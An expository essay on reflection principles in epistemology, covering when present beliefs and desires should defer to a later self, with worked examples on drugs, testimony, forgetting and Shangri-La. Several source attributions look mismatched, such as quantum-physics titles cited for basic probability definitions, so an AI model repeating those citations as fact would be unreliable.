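# When to Defer to a Later Self: Reflection Principles under Forgetting, Self-Locating Belief and Changing Values

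## The principles and the terms they use

A reflection principle is a rule about how a person's present attitudes should fit the attitudes they expect to have later. Under the best-known one, what someone believes today should agree with their best estimate of what they will believe tomorrow. Bas van Fraassen named the principle in 1984 in *Belief and the Will*. Philosophers have argued over it ever since, because it follows from probability theory for an ideally careful reasoner but seems to be terrible advice for someone who expects to be drunk. Later writers extended the idea to desires and ethical values. In each case, the practical question is how far to defer to one's later self.

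### Credence, expectation and desirability

On Friday evening Nora is choosing between a picnic and a museum for Saturday. She thinks rain is somewhat less likely than not. Her *credence* in rain is how strongly she believes it will rain, expressed as a probability from 0 (certain that it will stay dry) to 1 (certain that it will rain). *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper* (2023), a work on the interpretation of quantum mechanics that relies heavily on reflection, defines an agent's credence in an event as the price at which she would think it fair either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.

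Nora also owns a barometer, which she will read on Saturday morning. Her credences on Friday look like this:

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls overnight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Barometer holds steady | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Her credence in rain *given* a falling barometer is the share of the top row that rain takes up, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Given a steady barometer, it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. *Conditionalization* is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing stronger, should then have the credence in A that she previously had in A given E (Briggs 2009, *Distorted Reflection*). So if Nora conditionalizes, her credence in rain will be either 0.6 or 0.2 after she wakes up and looks at the dial.

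An *expectation* is an average of possible values, each weighted by how probable the agent now thinks it is. Nora's expectation for her Saturday credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Her credence on Saturday will not be 0.4, though. It will have either risen to 0.6 or fallen to 0.2, and she doesn't yet know which.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by some set of values. Suppose that Nora's assigns 10 to a dry picnic, 0 to a wet one and 5 to the museum in any weather. *Desirability* is how strongly she wants something to be true or done, all things considered. In a simple case like this one, her expected utility can measure it. On Friday the picnic's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is higher than the museum's 5. On Saturday it will be 4 if the barometer has fallen and 8 if it has not. The picnic's desirability changes because her credence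 in rain changes, while her utilities stay fixed.

### Belief reflection in two forms

Write P₀ for an agent's credences now and P₁ for her credences at some later time. The *conditional form* of belief reflection, which is the one van Fraassen proposed in 1984, is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

In words: supposing that my later credence in A will be r, my present credence in A is r. The other form, which the rest of the discussion will simply call *belief reflection*, equates present credence with expected later credence:

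P₀(A) = E₀[P₁(A)].

*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) shows in two steps that the conditional form implies the other. By the law of total probability, P₀(A) is the sum of P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) × P₀(P₁(A) = r) over every value r that the later credence might take. The conditional form lets us replace the first factor in each term with r, which leaves the sum of r × P₀(P₁(A) = r). This sum is the expectation of P₁(A). The derivation assumes that the agent is sure she will have some precise credence in A at the later time.

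Nora's numbers come from *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024), which leaves the events abstract. An agent has credence 0.5 in F. She expects her credence in E to become 0.6 if she learns F and 0.2 if she learns that F is false. Belief reflection then requires her credence in E today to be 0.4. The paper also describes an agent who violates belief reflection. She knows that if a fair coin lands heads, she will find out and become certain of it, but if it lands tails, she will fail to update and stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her credence now is 0.5.

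The converse fails, since belief reflection can hold when the conditional form does not. Suppose that Nora, having lost the barometer, plans to read a newspaper columnist who will leave her with a credence in rain of either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. She thinks the columnist exaggerates, so her present credence in rain is 0.6 conditional on ending up at 0.8, and 0.4 conditional on ending up at 0.2. Her overall present credence is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, which equals her expected later credence. Belief reflection holds because the two exaggerations cancel, but the conditional form fails at both values. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's *Reflections on reflection* (1994) introduces a character, "Rational Joe", whose errors cancel in a similar way. As Briggs describes him, Joe admits that he may misjudge his evidence tomorrow but expects to overrate it as much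 as he underrates it, so his expected later credence is still the right one to hold today.

The gap closes if the matching requirement covers every quantity that Nora can estimate and if she will know on Saturday what her credences are. Van Fraassen (1995) proved this in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* with a specially built quantity. In Nora's case, let it equal 0 unless her later credence in rain is 0.8. If her later credence is 0.8, let it equal 0.2 if it rains and −0.8 if it stays dry. On Saturday she must estimate this quantity at zero, because either her credence is not 0.8, or it is and she computes 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. On Friday she estimates it at 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8) = −0.1. The mismatch was already there, but comparing her credences in rain alone would not reveal it. A match on one proposition is therefore weak evidence that an agent trusts its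 later self.

*Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) points out that the principle constrains present beliefs about future ones but gives no method for removing a conflict. An agent who fails the test therefore has to choose which number to change. If Nora had credence 0.5 in rain alongside her other numbers, she could lower it to 0.4, raise her credence in a falling barometer to 0.75, or decide that she had misjudged how much the barometer will change her credence in rain.

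### Why a predictable change of mind looks irrational

Van Fraassen imagines a weather forecaster, Piero, who issues a forecast at 6 p.m. and a revised one at 8 the next morning. Tonight Piero announces a 50% chance of rain, but under his manual of procedures, the morning figure will be below 20% whatever the overnight data turn out to be. A listener who must decide tonight whether to take an umbrella tomorrow wants the evening forecast to be the best available estimate of the morning one, and Piero's procedures guarantee that 50% is too high.

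The fault also appears in a track record. Suppose a cruder forecaster says "rain" when the probability exceeds 2/3 and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and that on 100 days he said "rain" in the evening but "some chance of rain" the next morning. If it rained on fewer than two thirds of those days, the evening forecasts were wrong too often, and if it rained on more, the morning forecasts understated the chance of rain. A good forecaster can have such a run through bad luck, but here the manual makes it inevitable.

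Cases like these led van Fraassen to a version of the principle that also covers people without precise credences. A person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have. In the barometer case, Nora's present opinion must lie somewhere from 0.2 to 0.6. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* observes that Leonard Savage's older sure-thing principle is nearly a special case. If the probability of A will be the same number whatever one learns, it should already be that number.

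None of this needs a separate argument for an agent who is certain to conditionalize. Her possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so exactly one of them will turn out true. Her expected later credence in rain is then P₀(rain | falls) × P₀(falls) + P₀(rain | steady) × P₀(steady). The two products are the cells in the rain column of the table, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to her present credence of 0.4. If one piece of evidence would raise her credence, the other must lower it, and the two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. If she can predict an average change in her credence, it must therefore come from something other than conditionalizing on evidence, or from a mistake in her present numbers.

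### Van Fraassen's case and the problem of Ulysses

In 1984 van Fraassen supported the conditional form with a betting argument: a bookmaker could offer a violator a series of bets, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. A view about what people do when they state a credence underlay the argument. *Reflections on reflection* calls this view voluntarism and contrasts it with descriptivism. A descriptivist takes "rain seems 80% likely to me" to report a fact about the speaker's mind, while a voluntarist takes it to make a commitment, much as "I intend to marry you" does. Van Fraassen later acknowledged that the statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle in 1983.

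Critics answered with versions of the story of Ulysses. One of them, David Christensen, wrote that in some cases obeying reflection would be "downright stupid". Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. He believes now that steering toward the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to be convinced, while the song lasts, that the rocks mean peace and happiness. If he is sure that his later credence in this will be 0.95, the conditional form sets his present credence at 0.95 too, and he should tell the crew not to tie him up.

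In his 1995 paper, van Fraassen gave up the betting argument but kept the principle. Richard Jeffrey had suggested limiting reflection to changes of mind that the agent considers reasonable. Van Fraassen wanted to defend the principle without amending it, so he had to show that Ulysses either is not rational or does not violate it. If the song will overpower Ulysses completely, whatever he shouts from the mast is no more his opinion than words muttered in sleep or dictated by a torturer. Reflection then has nothing to apply to, just as if he expected to be dead. If he will instead keep enough control to form considered judgments, he should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than forecast his own conversion as he might forecast grey hair.

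Van Fraassen illustrates that resolve with a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and who learns that her own diet will lack the nutrient for five years. Because she knows this in advance, she can discount the pull toward materialism when she feels it. Similarly, people who predict rain from their aching chilblains start to require more pain before doing so when the condition worsens. Van Fraassen argued that announcing "I will come to believe this, for no good reason" instead would resemble saying "it will rain and I do not believe that it will", which could be true but expresses an opinion nobody can coherently hold. He conceded that a person may foresee giving in to epistemic temptation, much as someone may foresee cheating on taxes against their own standards, and he counted that as a real violation.

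The defence is ingenious, but it depends heavily on what counts as an opinion. Van Fraassen described a continuum from brain death to the conscientious forecaster, with fear, fatigue, alcohol and infatuation in between. Suppose a diner expects to feel perfectly fit to drive after two bottles of Bordeaux. By most standards that will be a genuine opinion, though a bad one. The critic Patrick Maher raised a similar case involving ten drinks, and van Fraassen replied that nobody is certain of the effect, since drink sometimes produces gloom or underconfidence. That is fair, but a merely probable effect still shifts the average later opinion. Resolving to be careful also doesn't settle how likely the resolution is to hold, which the diner needs to know before deciding who keeps the car keys. For someone deciding whether to defer, Jeffrey's amendment and van Fraassen's exemption both amount to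 nearly the same instruction, which is to look into how the later opinion will arise before matching it.

### Desires, ethics and the order of the questions

Arntzenius (2008) proposed a principle for desires, *desire reflection*, under which an option's present desirability should equal the expected value of its later desirability. Nora's picnic meets this requirement because its present desirability is 6, which equals 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8. His *weak desire reflection* requires the two to be equal only when desires change through conditionalizing on evidence.

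*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an artificial agent that is unsure which of several candidate utility functions is correct and learns about this as it acts. Armstrong's principle of *conservation of expected ethics* requires that no action change the expected value of the agent's later credence in any candidate.

Someone deciding how far to defer to a later self can work through five questions. Their order matters because desirability depends on credence, so a difference in desires is hard to interpret until one knows whether the later beliefs are sound.

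1. **Will the later self have learned something?** If new evidence, properly handled, is all that separates the two selves, the present self should defer. Ulysses fails here, since the song tells him nothing about the rocks.
2. **Will it have forgotten something?** A month from now Nora may be unsure whether it rained on the day of the picnic. That is no reason for doubt while she is standing in the rain.
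3. **Will it have lost track of its location?** Beliefs about who, where or when one is are *self-locating beliefs*, and they can shift merely because time passes. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* establishes the range version of reflection for agents who forget nothing and always know the time, which is why forgetting and disorientation each need a check of their own.
4. **Will it have changed its values?** Nora may simply stop enjoying picnics. Her later ranking would then differ from her present one even if both selves agreed about the weather.
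5. **Will it have been steered?** *Steering* means acting so as to influence which values one will later hold. If Nora can choose the company that will shape her tastes, her present preferences may already be selecting the later self whose verdict she proposes to trust.

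## How to check whether a later opinion deserves deference

Suppose Nora learns on Friday that her credence in rain on Saturday morning will be 0.6. She should adopt 0.6 at once if she is sure that she will reach it by reading the barometer correctly and reasoning properly from what she sees. Briggs stated this requirement as two exact conditions and proved that anyone certain of both must satisfy the conditional form of reflection, a result called *Qualified Reflection*. Hardly anyone is certain of both, so Briggs also worked out how much to discount a later opinion that may be faulty.

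### Qualified Reflection and its proof

List everything an agent might learn between now and the later time as B₁, B₂ and so on, where each B is a complete account of what she learns. For Nora the list could be "the barometer falls" and "the barometer holds steady". Qualified Reflection is the conditional form, P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r, with the proviso that for every B on the list:

- (i) P₀(P₁(A | B) = P₀(A | B)) = 1
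- (ii) P₀(B | P₁(B) = 1) = 1

Condition (i) requires certainty that one will conditionalize, at least where A is concerned. Nora's credence in rain, conditional on a falling barometer, is now 0.6. If she still has that conditional credence on Saturday and has become certain that the barometer fell, her credence in rain will be 0.6, as conditionalization requires. Condition (i) fails if she thinks that seeing the needle fall might frighten her into a credence of 0.9. Condition (ii) requires certainty that the evidence will be true. It fails if Nora thinks she might misread the dial in poor light and become certain of a fall that never happened.

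Briggs assumes that the agent knows her present credences, including the conditional ones, and can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. Briggs also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

Both conditions concern what the agent is certain of, not what will actually happen. The proof guarantees nothing for someone who will conditionalize perfectly but doubts that she will. Briggs endorses the criticism that van Fraassen's argument that conditionalizing leads to reflection confused the opinions a person might reach with the opinions she thinks she might reach.

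The proof is easier to follow if two pieces of evidence lead to the same credence. Suppose, then, that Nora's barometer also records when the pressure fell:

| What Nora learns | Probability | Probability of this and rain | Credence in rain given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell before midnight | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Fell after midnight | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Held steady | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Let A be rain and r be 0.6.

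1. By the definition of conditional probability, P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) is the probability that A is true and her later credence is r, divided by the probability that her later credence is r.
2. Split the top and bottom of this fraction according to what she becomes certain of. She reaches r by becoming certain of some B for which P₁(A | B) = r. The top is now the sum, over those Bs, of P₀(A | P₁(B) = 1) × P₀(P₁(B) = 1), and the bottom is the sum of P₀(P₁(B) = 1). Nora has two such routes to 0.6, one for each time at which the pressure might have fallen.
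3. Condition (ii) lets us replace "she becomes certain of B" with "B is true" throughout. If she becomes certain of B, then B is true. The reverse holds too, because exactly one B is true and she will become certain of exactly one. The top is now the sum of P₀(A | B) × P₀(B), and the bottom is the sum of P₀(B). For Nora, this is (0.18 + 0.12)/(0.3 + 0.2).
4. The sums still run over the Bs that *will* give A a credence of r. By condition (i), these are the same Bs that give A a credence of r *now*.
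5. Every P₀(A | B) left in the top sum therefore equals r. Take r outside the sum, and what remains on top cancels with the bottom, leaving r. For Nora, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

### The correction for expected error

Someone with even a slight suspicion that she will fail to conditionalize falls outside Qualified Reflection altogether. For her, Briggs offers *Distorted Reflection*:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

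Here D is the agent's expected departure from conditionalizing on true evidence, supposing that her later credence will be r:

D = Σ [r − P₀(A | W)] × P₀(W) / P₀(P₁(A) = r)

Each W is a situation in which a particular piece of evidence B is true and her later credence in A is r. The term in square brackets is the overshoot, which is her later credence minus the credence she now thinks would be right in W. The fraction P₀(W)/P₀(P₁(A) = r) is how likely W is, given that she ends up at r. So D is an average overshoot. She should adjust the later credence down if D is positive, because she then expects it to be too high, and up if D is negative.

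With the columnist who exaggerates, D is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if Nora ends up at 0.8, and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 if she ends up at 0.2.

D can vary with r, and an agent may have good reason to trust some of her possible later opinions more than others. Briggs gives the example of a scientific hypothesis that is hard to verify. If you believe it tomorrow to degree 0.45, you may well have weighed some evidence sensibly, but if you believe it to degree 1, it is more likely that something has gone wrong.

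D is often easier to calculate than it looks. Once the evidence is fixed, her holding a certain opinion usually has no further bearing on A, so P₀(A | W) equals P₀(A | B). She then needs to know what each piece of evidence supports and how likely each route to r is.

### A drug and a magician

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone certain to take it tonight knows what her credence in F, the proposition that she can fly, will be tomorrow. The conditional form would have her adopt 0.99 now. Qualified Reflection doesn't require this, and the condition that fails depends on how the drug works. If LSQ pushes her confidence beyond what her evidence supports, condition (i) fails. If it gives her false beliefs that would justify the confidence, condition (ii) fails. (Foreseen forgetting, as when a diner knows she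 will not remember tonight's spaghetti, also breaks condition (i).)

Briggs first supposes that no evidence could justify a credence of 0.99 in F and that believing one can fly has no bearing on whether one can. The agent should then keep her present credence, P₀(F), however she would come to have credence 0.99. D is 0.99 − P₀(F), so subtracting it from 0.99 gives her present credence. If that credence is 0.001, D is 0.989 and she should stay at 0.001.

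The second version allows for one piece of evidence that would justify the belief: God descends from the clouds and announces in a booming voice that she can fly. Her credence in F given the announcement is 0.99, and given anything else it is 0.001. She is certain to conditionalize, but LSQ would make her believe in the announcement whether or not it had happened. D is then 0.989 multiplied by

P₀(drug and no announcement) / [P₀(drug and no announcement) + P₀(announcement)].

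This fraction, D, is the probability that the drug alone is responsible, given that she ends up at 0.99. Suppose the probability of the announcement is 0.001, whether or not she takes the drug. If she has an even chance of taking LSQ, D is about 0.998, and her credence in F, given that she ends up at 0.99, should be only 0.003. If her chance of taking it is also 0.001, the drug and the announcement are about equally likely explanations, and the corrected credence rises to 0.496. How far she should defer to the later opinion therefore depends on how likely she is to take the drug, even though the drug is equally powerful in both cases.

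Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, described a more ordinary bad influence. Persi, a magician, has a 90% chance of knowing how a fair coin will land, but he is so persuasive that anyone who talks to him becomes certain he is right. Suppose he says heads. There is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing correctly and a 5% chance that he is guessing wrongly, so the right credence in heads is 0.95. The listener's later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05. Maher gave the right credence as 0.9, which leaves out the lucky guesses.

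Briggs then checks whether describing the evidence in finer detail makes a difference. Suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but the listener will believe him either way. If she ends up certain of heads, there is a 90% chance that he spoke slowly, in which case her certainty is justified and the overshoot is zero. There is a 10% chance that he spoke quickly, in which case she should have stayed at 0.5 and the overshoot is 0.5. The average overshoot is again 0.05. She is sure to be slightly overconfident in the original version, whereas here her confidence is probably justified but could be far too high.

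Foreseeing that a source will lead you into error is not always a reason to avoid it. Maher imagines a bookmaker who pays $1 for a correct call on the coin and takes $2 for a wrong one. A person who has not talked to Persi will decline, since at even odds the bet loses 50 cents on average. If she talks to him, she will bet on whatever he says, and by Maher's figures she can expect to gain 70 cents, or 85 cents with the lucky guesses included. She will be overconfident, but the bet is worth taking whether the probability that he is right is 0.95 or 1. If a wrong call costs $30, however, her overconfidence after talking to Persi will lead her to take a bet that, by her present estimate, loses 55 cents on average.

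Maher contrasts Persi with a drug that randomly makes people certain of heads or certain of tails. For the drug, D is 0.5. Anyone who followed unqualified reflection would expect to win $1 by taking the drug and then betting, and so would think it irrational to refuse.

Maher shows that whether a later opinion comes from testimony or a drug doesn't settle whether it deserves deference. If Persi has no idea how the coin will land, listening to him is no better than taking the drug. And if a benevolent genie will make the coin land whichever way the drug makes people believe, the drug is as good as a reliable witness. In the genie's case D is zero, even though taking the drug isn't conditionalizing on evidence. So although Briggs's two conditions are enough to justify deference, an opinion can deserve it without meeting them.

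### A scientist and a university

Briggs adapts the next case from Bovens's *P and I will believe that not-P* (1995). A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, H. She also knows that most small-town scientists justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Reflection seems to require her to lower her credence in H now. The objection to this is that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, so she should stand by H until the evidence arrives.

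Briggs accepts that reflection applies here. The scientist expects to conditionalize and expects her evidence to be true, so both conditions hold. Her present credence in H, conditional on her later credence in H being 0.01, must therefore be 0.01.

This applies only on the supposition that the doubts will come, so it is less harsh than it sounds. How far she must lower her overall credence depends on how likely she thinks the doubts are. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of ending up at 0.01 and a 20% chance of ending up at 0.95, her credence today should be about 0.2. To keep it at 0.9, she can assign at most about a 10% chance to ending up at 0.01, even if the only alternative is becoming certain of H. The objection leaves out some evidence she already has against H, namely the record of other scientists in her position. She could reasonably deny that the record applies to her, but then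 she should also stop expecting to change her mind.

Details can change the verdict. If she expects the coming evidence to mislead her, the case resembles Persi's. If she expects the evidence to be false, the case resembles the second version of LSQ. Briggs also allows that a scientist may have practical reasons to believe in her work more strongly than the evidence warrants, since confidence may help a career or even a discipline. Schwarz goes further in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), arguing that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence.

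Van Fraassen had considered a similar difficulty. In his example, he has just read a convincing article and has credence 0.98 that croissants are healthy, but he knows that he often changes his mind about such things. His expected later credence could then be well below 0.98. He replies that his later opinion may be vague. He might say only that croissants are at least a ninth as likely to be healthy as not, which fits any credence from 0.1 to 1, including 0.98. This reply helps someone whose later opinion will be vague, but the scientist expects to have a definite and very low credence.

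The last case is Briggs's own. The professors at William James University are all voluntarists about belief, who think the will properly plays a part in deciding what to believe. An agnostic applicant expects that studying there would raise her credence in God's existence to 0.9. The conditional form sets her credence at 0.9 on the supposition that this happens, but enrolling doesn't seem to be evidence that God exists. Briggs distinguishes three readings. To put numbers on them, suppose the applicant's present credence is 0.5.

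Suppose she will end up at 0.9. She may regard the university as a trap that will ruin her standards. If her later belief has no bearing on the truth, D is 0.4 and she should stay at 0.5, as in the first LSQ case. Or she may regard it as an education, perhaps because she is bad at gathering evidence about God and the university will make her sensitive to a more sentimental kind. Both conditions then hold, D is zero and she should defer. She may also think it is a mixture. If she gives the trap and the education equal chances, D is 0.2 and the corrected credence is 0.7. If she instead thinks that the sentimental evidence will be real but that she will slightly overvalue it, so that 0.8 would be right, D is 0.1.

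Briggs acknowledges that the education reading works only if the university doesn't give its students good reason to doubt conditionalization itself. The reading also depends on the applicant's present standards, because D compares her later credence with P₀(A | W), the credence those standards support. It assumes that she already thinks sentimental evidence is worth having and lacks only the skill to find it. If she now thinks such evidence worthless, her present standards will count the change as an error, however wise her later self may be. The correction therefore gives no independent way to check whether those standards are any good.

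### Green and Hitchcock's defence

Green and Hitchcock defended reflection without adding conditions. They took it to describe Rational Joe, whose errors cancel on average and who corrects his mistakes as soon as he notices them. Van Fraassen similarly argued that a person can expect to be careless or mistaken without violating his own principle, reflection, as long as the mistakes do not lead away from the truth in a predictable direction.

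Expecting no systematic error is a good defence of belief reflection but, as in the columnist example, it does not establish the conditional form. Suppose Joe's present credence in A is 0.5, and his evidence tomorrow is equally likely to support a credence of 0.4 or 0.6. Whatever the evidence is, he will misjudge the credence it supports by 0.1, and he is equally likely to go too high or too low.

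| Joe's later credence | Probability | Credence the evidence supports | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 or 0.6, equally likely | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Joe's expected later credence is 0.5, so belief reflection holds. But if he learns that his later credence will be 0.7, he should adopt 0.6, because an unusually high opinion must be an overestimate. The conditional form holds only in the middle row, where the two possible errors cancel. In general, an agent's present credence equals her expected later credence minus the average value of D. Joe's average is zero, which justifies deferring to his later opinion on average, but not to every opinion he might form.

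Even where Joe's errors cancel, Briggs regards the match as "something of a lucky evidential coincidence". It arises because Joe has no useful information about how he will go wrong, not because he trusts his later judgment. Many people do have such information. For example, they know that they get overconfident when tired and suspect that they can't stop it. Briggs argues that if they copied Joe, they would be like people who copied the angels' policy of never apologizing without having their virtues.

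Briggs also objects that none of the counterexamples depends on an actual mishap. A person who thinks she *might* take LSQ already has reason to violate reflection, and admitting that she is fallible is hardly a fault. Green and Hitchcock's *Reflections on reflection* concludes only that a proper interpretation of the principle leaves the status of Christensen's examples open.

### Whether the correction is only algebra

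If we average P₀(A | W) over all the ways of ending up at r, we simply get P₀(A | P₁(A) = r). So D equals r − P₀(A | P₁(A) = r), and Distorted Reflection becomes

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − [r − P₀(A | P₁(A) = r)].

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, calls this formula an "obvious theorem of the probability calculus". Every agent with coherent credences satisfies it. That includes someone who thinks that LSQ reveals the truth about human flight, since D is zero for her, so the formula can't be used to show that she is mistaken.

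Maher had already argued that restricting reflection to "reasonable" changes of mind, as Jeffrey did, would not save it. If a reasonable change is one with a certain kind of cause, such as testimony, then Persi is a counterexample. If it is one that the agent regards as learning, the principle is empty, because on Maher's account, to regard a change as learning just is to satisfy reflection with respect to it. Defining a reasonable change as one that it would be rational to bring about does not help either, since it can be rational to talk to Persi. Three decades later, Spohn (2023) wrote that reflection is well known to hold only under restrictions, but he found no clear account in the literature of how to amend or complete it.

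Qualified Reflection survives Maher's dilemma fairly well. Its conditions do not mention any match between present and later credences, so a person can be certain that both conditions hold and still violate the principle. A scientist might be sure that she will respond correctly to true evidence, yet have credence 0.5 in H on the supposition that her credence in H will fall to 0.01. Those credences are incoherent, and she could discover this from the proof, so the principle is empty only in the sense that every theorem of probability is.

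The correction needs a different defence. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows simply from the probability axioms, but which people use all the time because it expresses a quantity that is hard to estimate in terms of others that are easier. The comparison fits some cases better than others. It fits Persi's case very well, because a listener can work out D from how often he knows the answer and how often a guess succeeds, without first asking how far to trust her own later certainty. The calculation is also useful in the version of LSQ with the announcement, since few people would guess that the result is 0.496. In the first version of LSQ, however, the agent must first judge that a drugged belief has no bearing on the facts, and the calculation then just gives back the agent's present credence. In the William James University case, nearly all the difficulty is in deciding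 which of the three readings is true.

The correction is therefore most useful to someone who can estimate the overshoot separately, such as from a track record. Suppose a doctor reviews her old notes and finds that the diagnoses she made with 0.9 confidence at the end of night shifts were right 70% of the time. If she has no reason to think the next shift will be different, her D for a credence of 0.9 is 0.2. She can decide in the afternoon to treat tonight's 0.9 as 0.7, even if she doesn't know why she becomes overconfident. Leaving the calculation until the end of the shift would be riskier, because she would be choosing the numbers with the same judgment she is trying to correct.

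## What to do when the later self will have forgotten something

A later opinion can be reasonable and still not deserve deference, because the person who holds it has lost information. William Talbott gave the best-known example in 1991. One evening he is certain that he is eating spaghetti, but he knows that in a year he will have forgotten the meal. Since he eats spaghetti about one night in ten, his credence that he ate it on that date will then be 0.1. The conditional form of reflection would require him to adopt a credence of 0.1 now, while he is still eating the spaghetti.

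A year from now, Talbott will know less than he does tonight, but his judgment will be fine, whereas alcohol or LSQ would damage it. Someone who can't remember a meal and knows his own habits ought to have credence 0.1. Van Fraassen's range version of reflection fails here too, since 0.1 is the only later credence Talbott expects and his present credence is 1. The same thing happens in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* to an agent who sees a coin land heads and later forgets. Briggs's correction gives the sensible answer that Talbott should stay certain. D is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the corrected credence is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

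It is harder to explain how he can reasonably reach 0.1 a year later, because conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. Smith (2013) explains why in a review of *Quitting Certainties*. If Talbott's credence in A is 1, then for any L he might learn, his credence in "A and L" equals his credence in L. His credence in A given L is the first divided by the second, which is still 1. In Smith's own example, his credence that a die lands six is 1/6 before the roll, 1 when he sees the six, and 1/6 again once he has forgotten it. He argues that forgetting may be a failing, but it is not a failure of rationality.

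### Two roads to Shangri-La

Arntzenius made the problem sharper in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). Guardians toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will reach Shangri-La. If it lands heads she goes by the mountains, and if it lands tails she goes by the sea. Someone who goes by the mountains keeps her memories. If she goes by the sea, the guardians erase her memory of the journey as she arrives and give her a memory of the mountains instead. She knows all this before she sets out. Her credence in having the mountain route should then develop as follows:

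| | Coin lands heads (mountains) | Coin lands tails (sea) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On the road | 1 | 0 |
| In Shangri-La | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start, belief reflection holds for both later stages. Her expected credence on the road is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and she is sure that her credence on arrival will be 0.5. Reflection fails on the mountain road because her credence is 1 and she knows it will drop to 0.5 at the gate. It also fails on the sea road, where her credence is 0 and will rise to 0.5.

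The sea traveller resembles Talbott because she loses a memory. The mountain traveller keeps her accurate memory of the mountains, and nothing at the gate surprises her. Yet it seems that she should stop being certain that she came by the mountains, because she would have the same apparent memory if she had come by the sea.

Arntzenius traces the problem to two different histories that end in the same experience. On the road, the traveller can tell from what she sees which history is hers. In Shangri-La she no longer can, so the credence she had concentrated on one history spreads over both. The fact that the other road would have led to the same experience is enough to cause this.

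How much credence she should give the other history depends on how often it would have produced the same experience. Suppose the guardians replace the memories of only one sea traveller in ten, and the others remember the sea. Someone who seems to remember the mountains should then have credence 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, that she saw them. Most everyday memories are even more reliable, because people rarely acquire vivid false memories of things like this morning's breakfast.

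### Whether one half is the right answer

Van Fraassen suggested to Arntzenius that the traveller's credence should become completely vague on arrival, covering the whole range from 0 to 1. Her certainty on the road would then lie within that range, so the range version of reflection would still hold. Van Fraassen had treated his own changeable views about croissants in much the same way.

Arntzenius replied by giving the traveller a companion who never looks out of the car window, and whose memories the guardians therefore leave alone. The companion starts with credence 0.5 and learns nothing about the route, so even van Fraassen should agree that the companion's credence is still 0.5 at the end. But on arrival, both know the same thing about the route, that a fair coin decided it. It would be odd if the traveller had to give up a precise credence just because she had looked at the view.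 The reply is convincing, and appealing to vague credences would not resolve Talbott's spaghetti case anyway, since his habits give his later self a precise credence.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues against the figure of one half. The traveller would have had the same apparent memory either way, but he argues that this matters only if the traveller's evidence consists of how things seem at the moment. On his view, a fact can become part of someone's evidence and stay there. For example, he knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he doesn't remember learning it. He also imagines that the traveller, whom he calls Hugh, wears a hidden camera and that a friend, Laurie, watches the mountain journey on a screen. That night Hugh and Laurie can seem to have the same evidence, and Laurie should clearly be sure of the route.

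There is also an argument from accuracy for staying certain. Schwarz asks what a traveller on the mountain road, about to go through the gate, should plan to believe inside if she wants her beliefs to be accurate. She should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains. But a traveller on the sea road should, for the same reason, plan to stay confident that she came by the sea, and inside Shangri-La they would have no evidence of whose plan to follow. Suppose they must therefore settle on a single credence x in having come by the mountains, and that inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. The expected inaccuracy, seen from the start, is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is smallest when x is 0.5.

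Weatherson may be right that the mountain traveller's evidence still includes the mountains. He also distinguishes whether a belief is rational from whether the person who holds it is wise, so one could call her certainty rational but unwise. But "stay certain if you really came by the mountains" is useless advice for someone who has to act in Shangri-La, so what follows takes one half as the credence to explain.

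### Spohn's backward-looking principle

In 2023 Spohn proposed turning reflection around for cases of forgetting. Where P₀ is again a person's credences at the earlier time and P₁ her credences at the later one, his *backward-looking principle* is

P₁(A | my earlier credences were P₀) = P₀(A).

Under this principle, supposing that I used to have these credences, my present credence in A is the one I had then. The principle applies to unfavourable changes, such as forgetting, getting drunk or giving in to prejudice, whereas van Fraassen's original principle applies to favourable ones, such as learning. Spohn combines them in the *full reflection principle*. Whether a person is in the earlier or the later state, her credence in A, supposing that the other state is such and such, should be the credence that belongs to the state she judges better.

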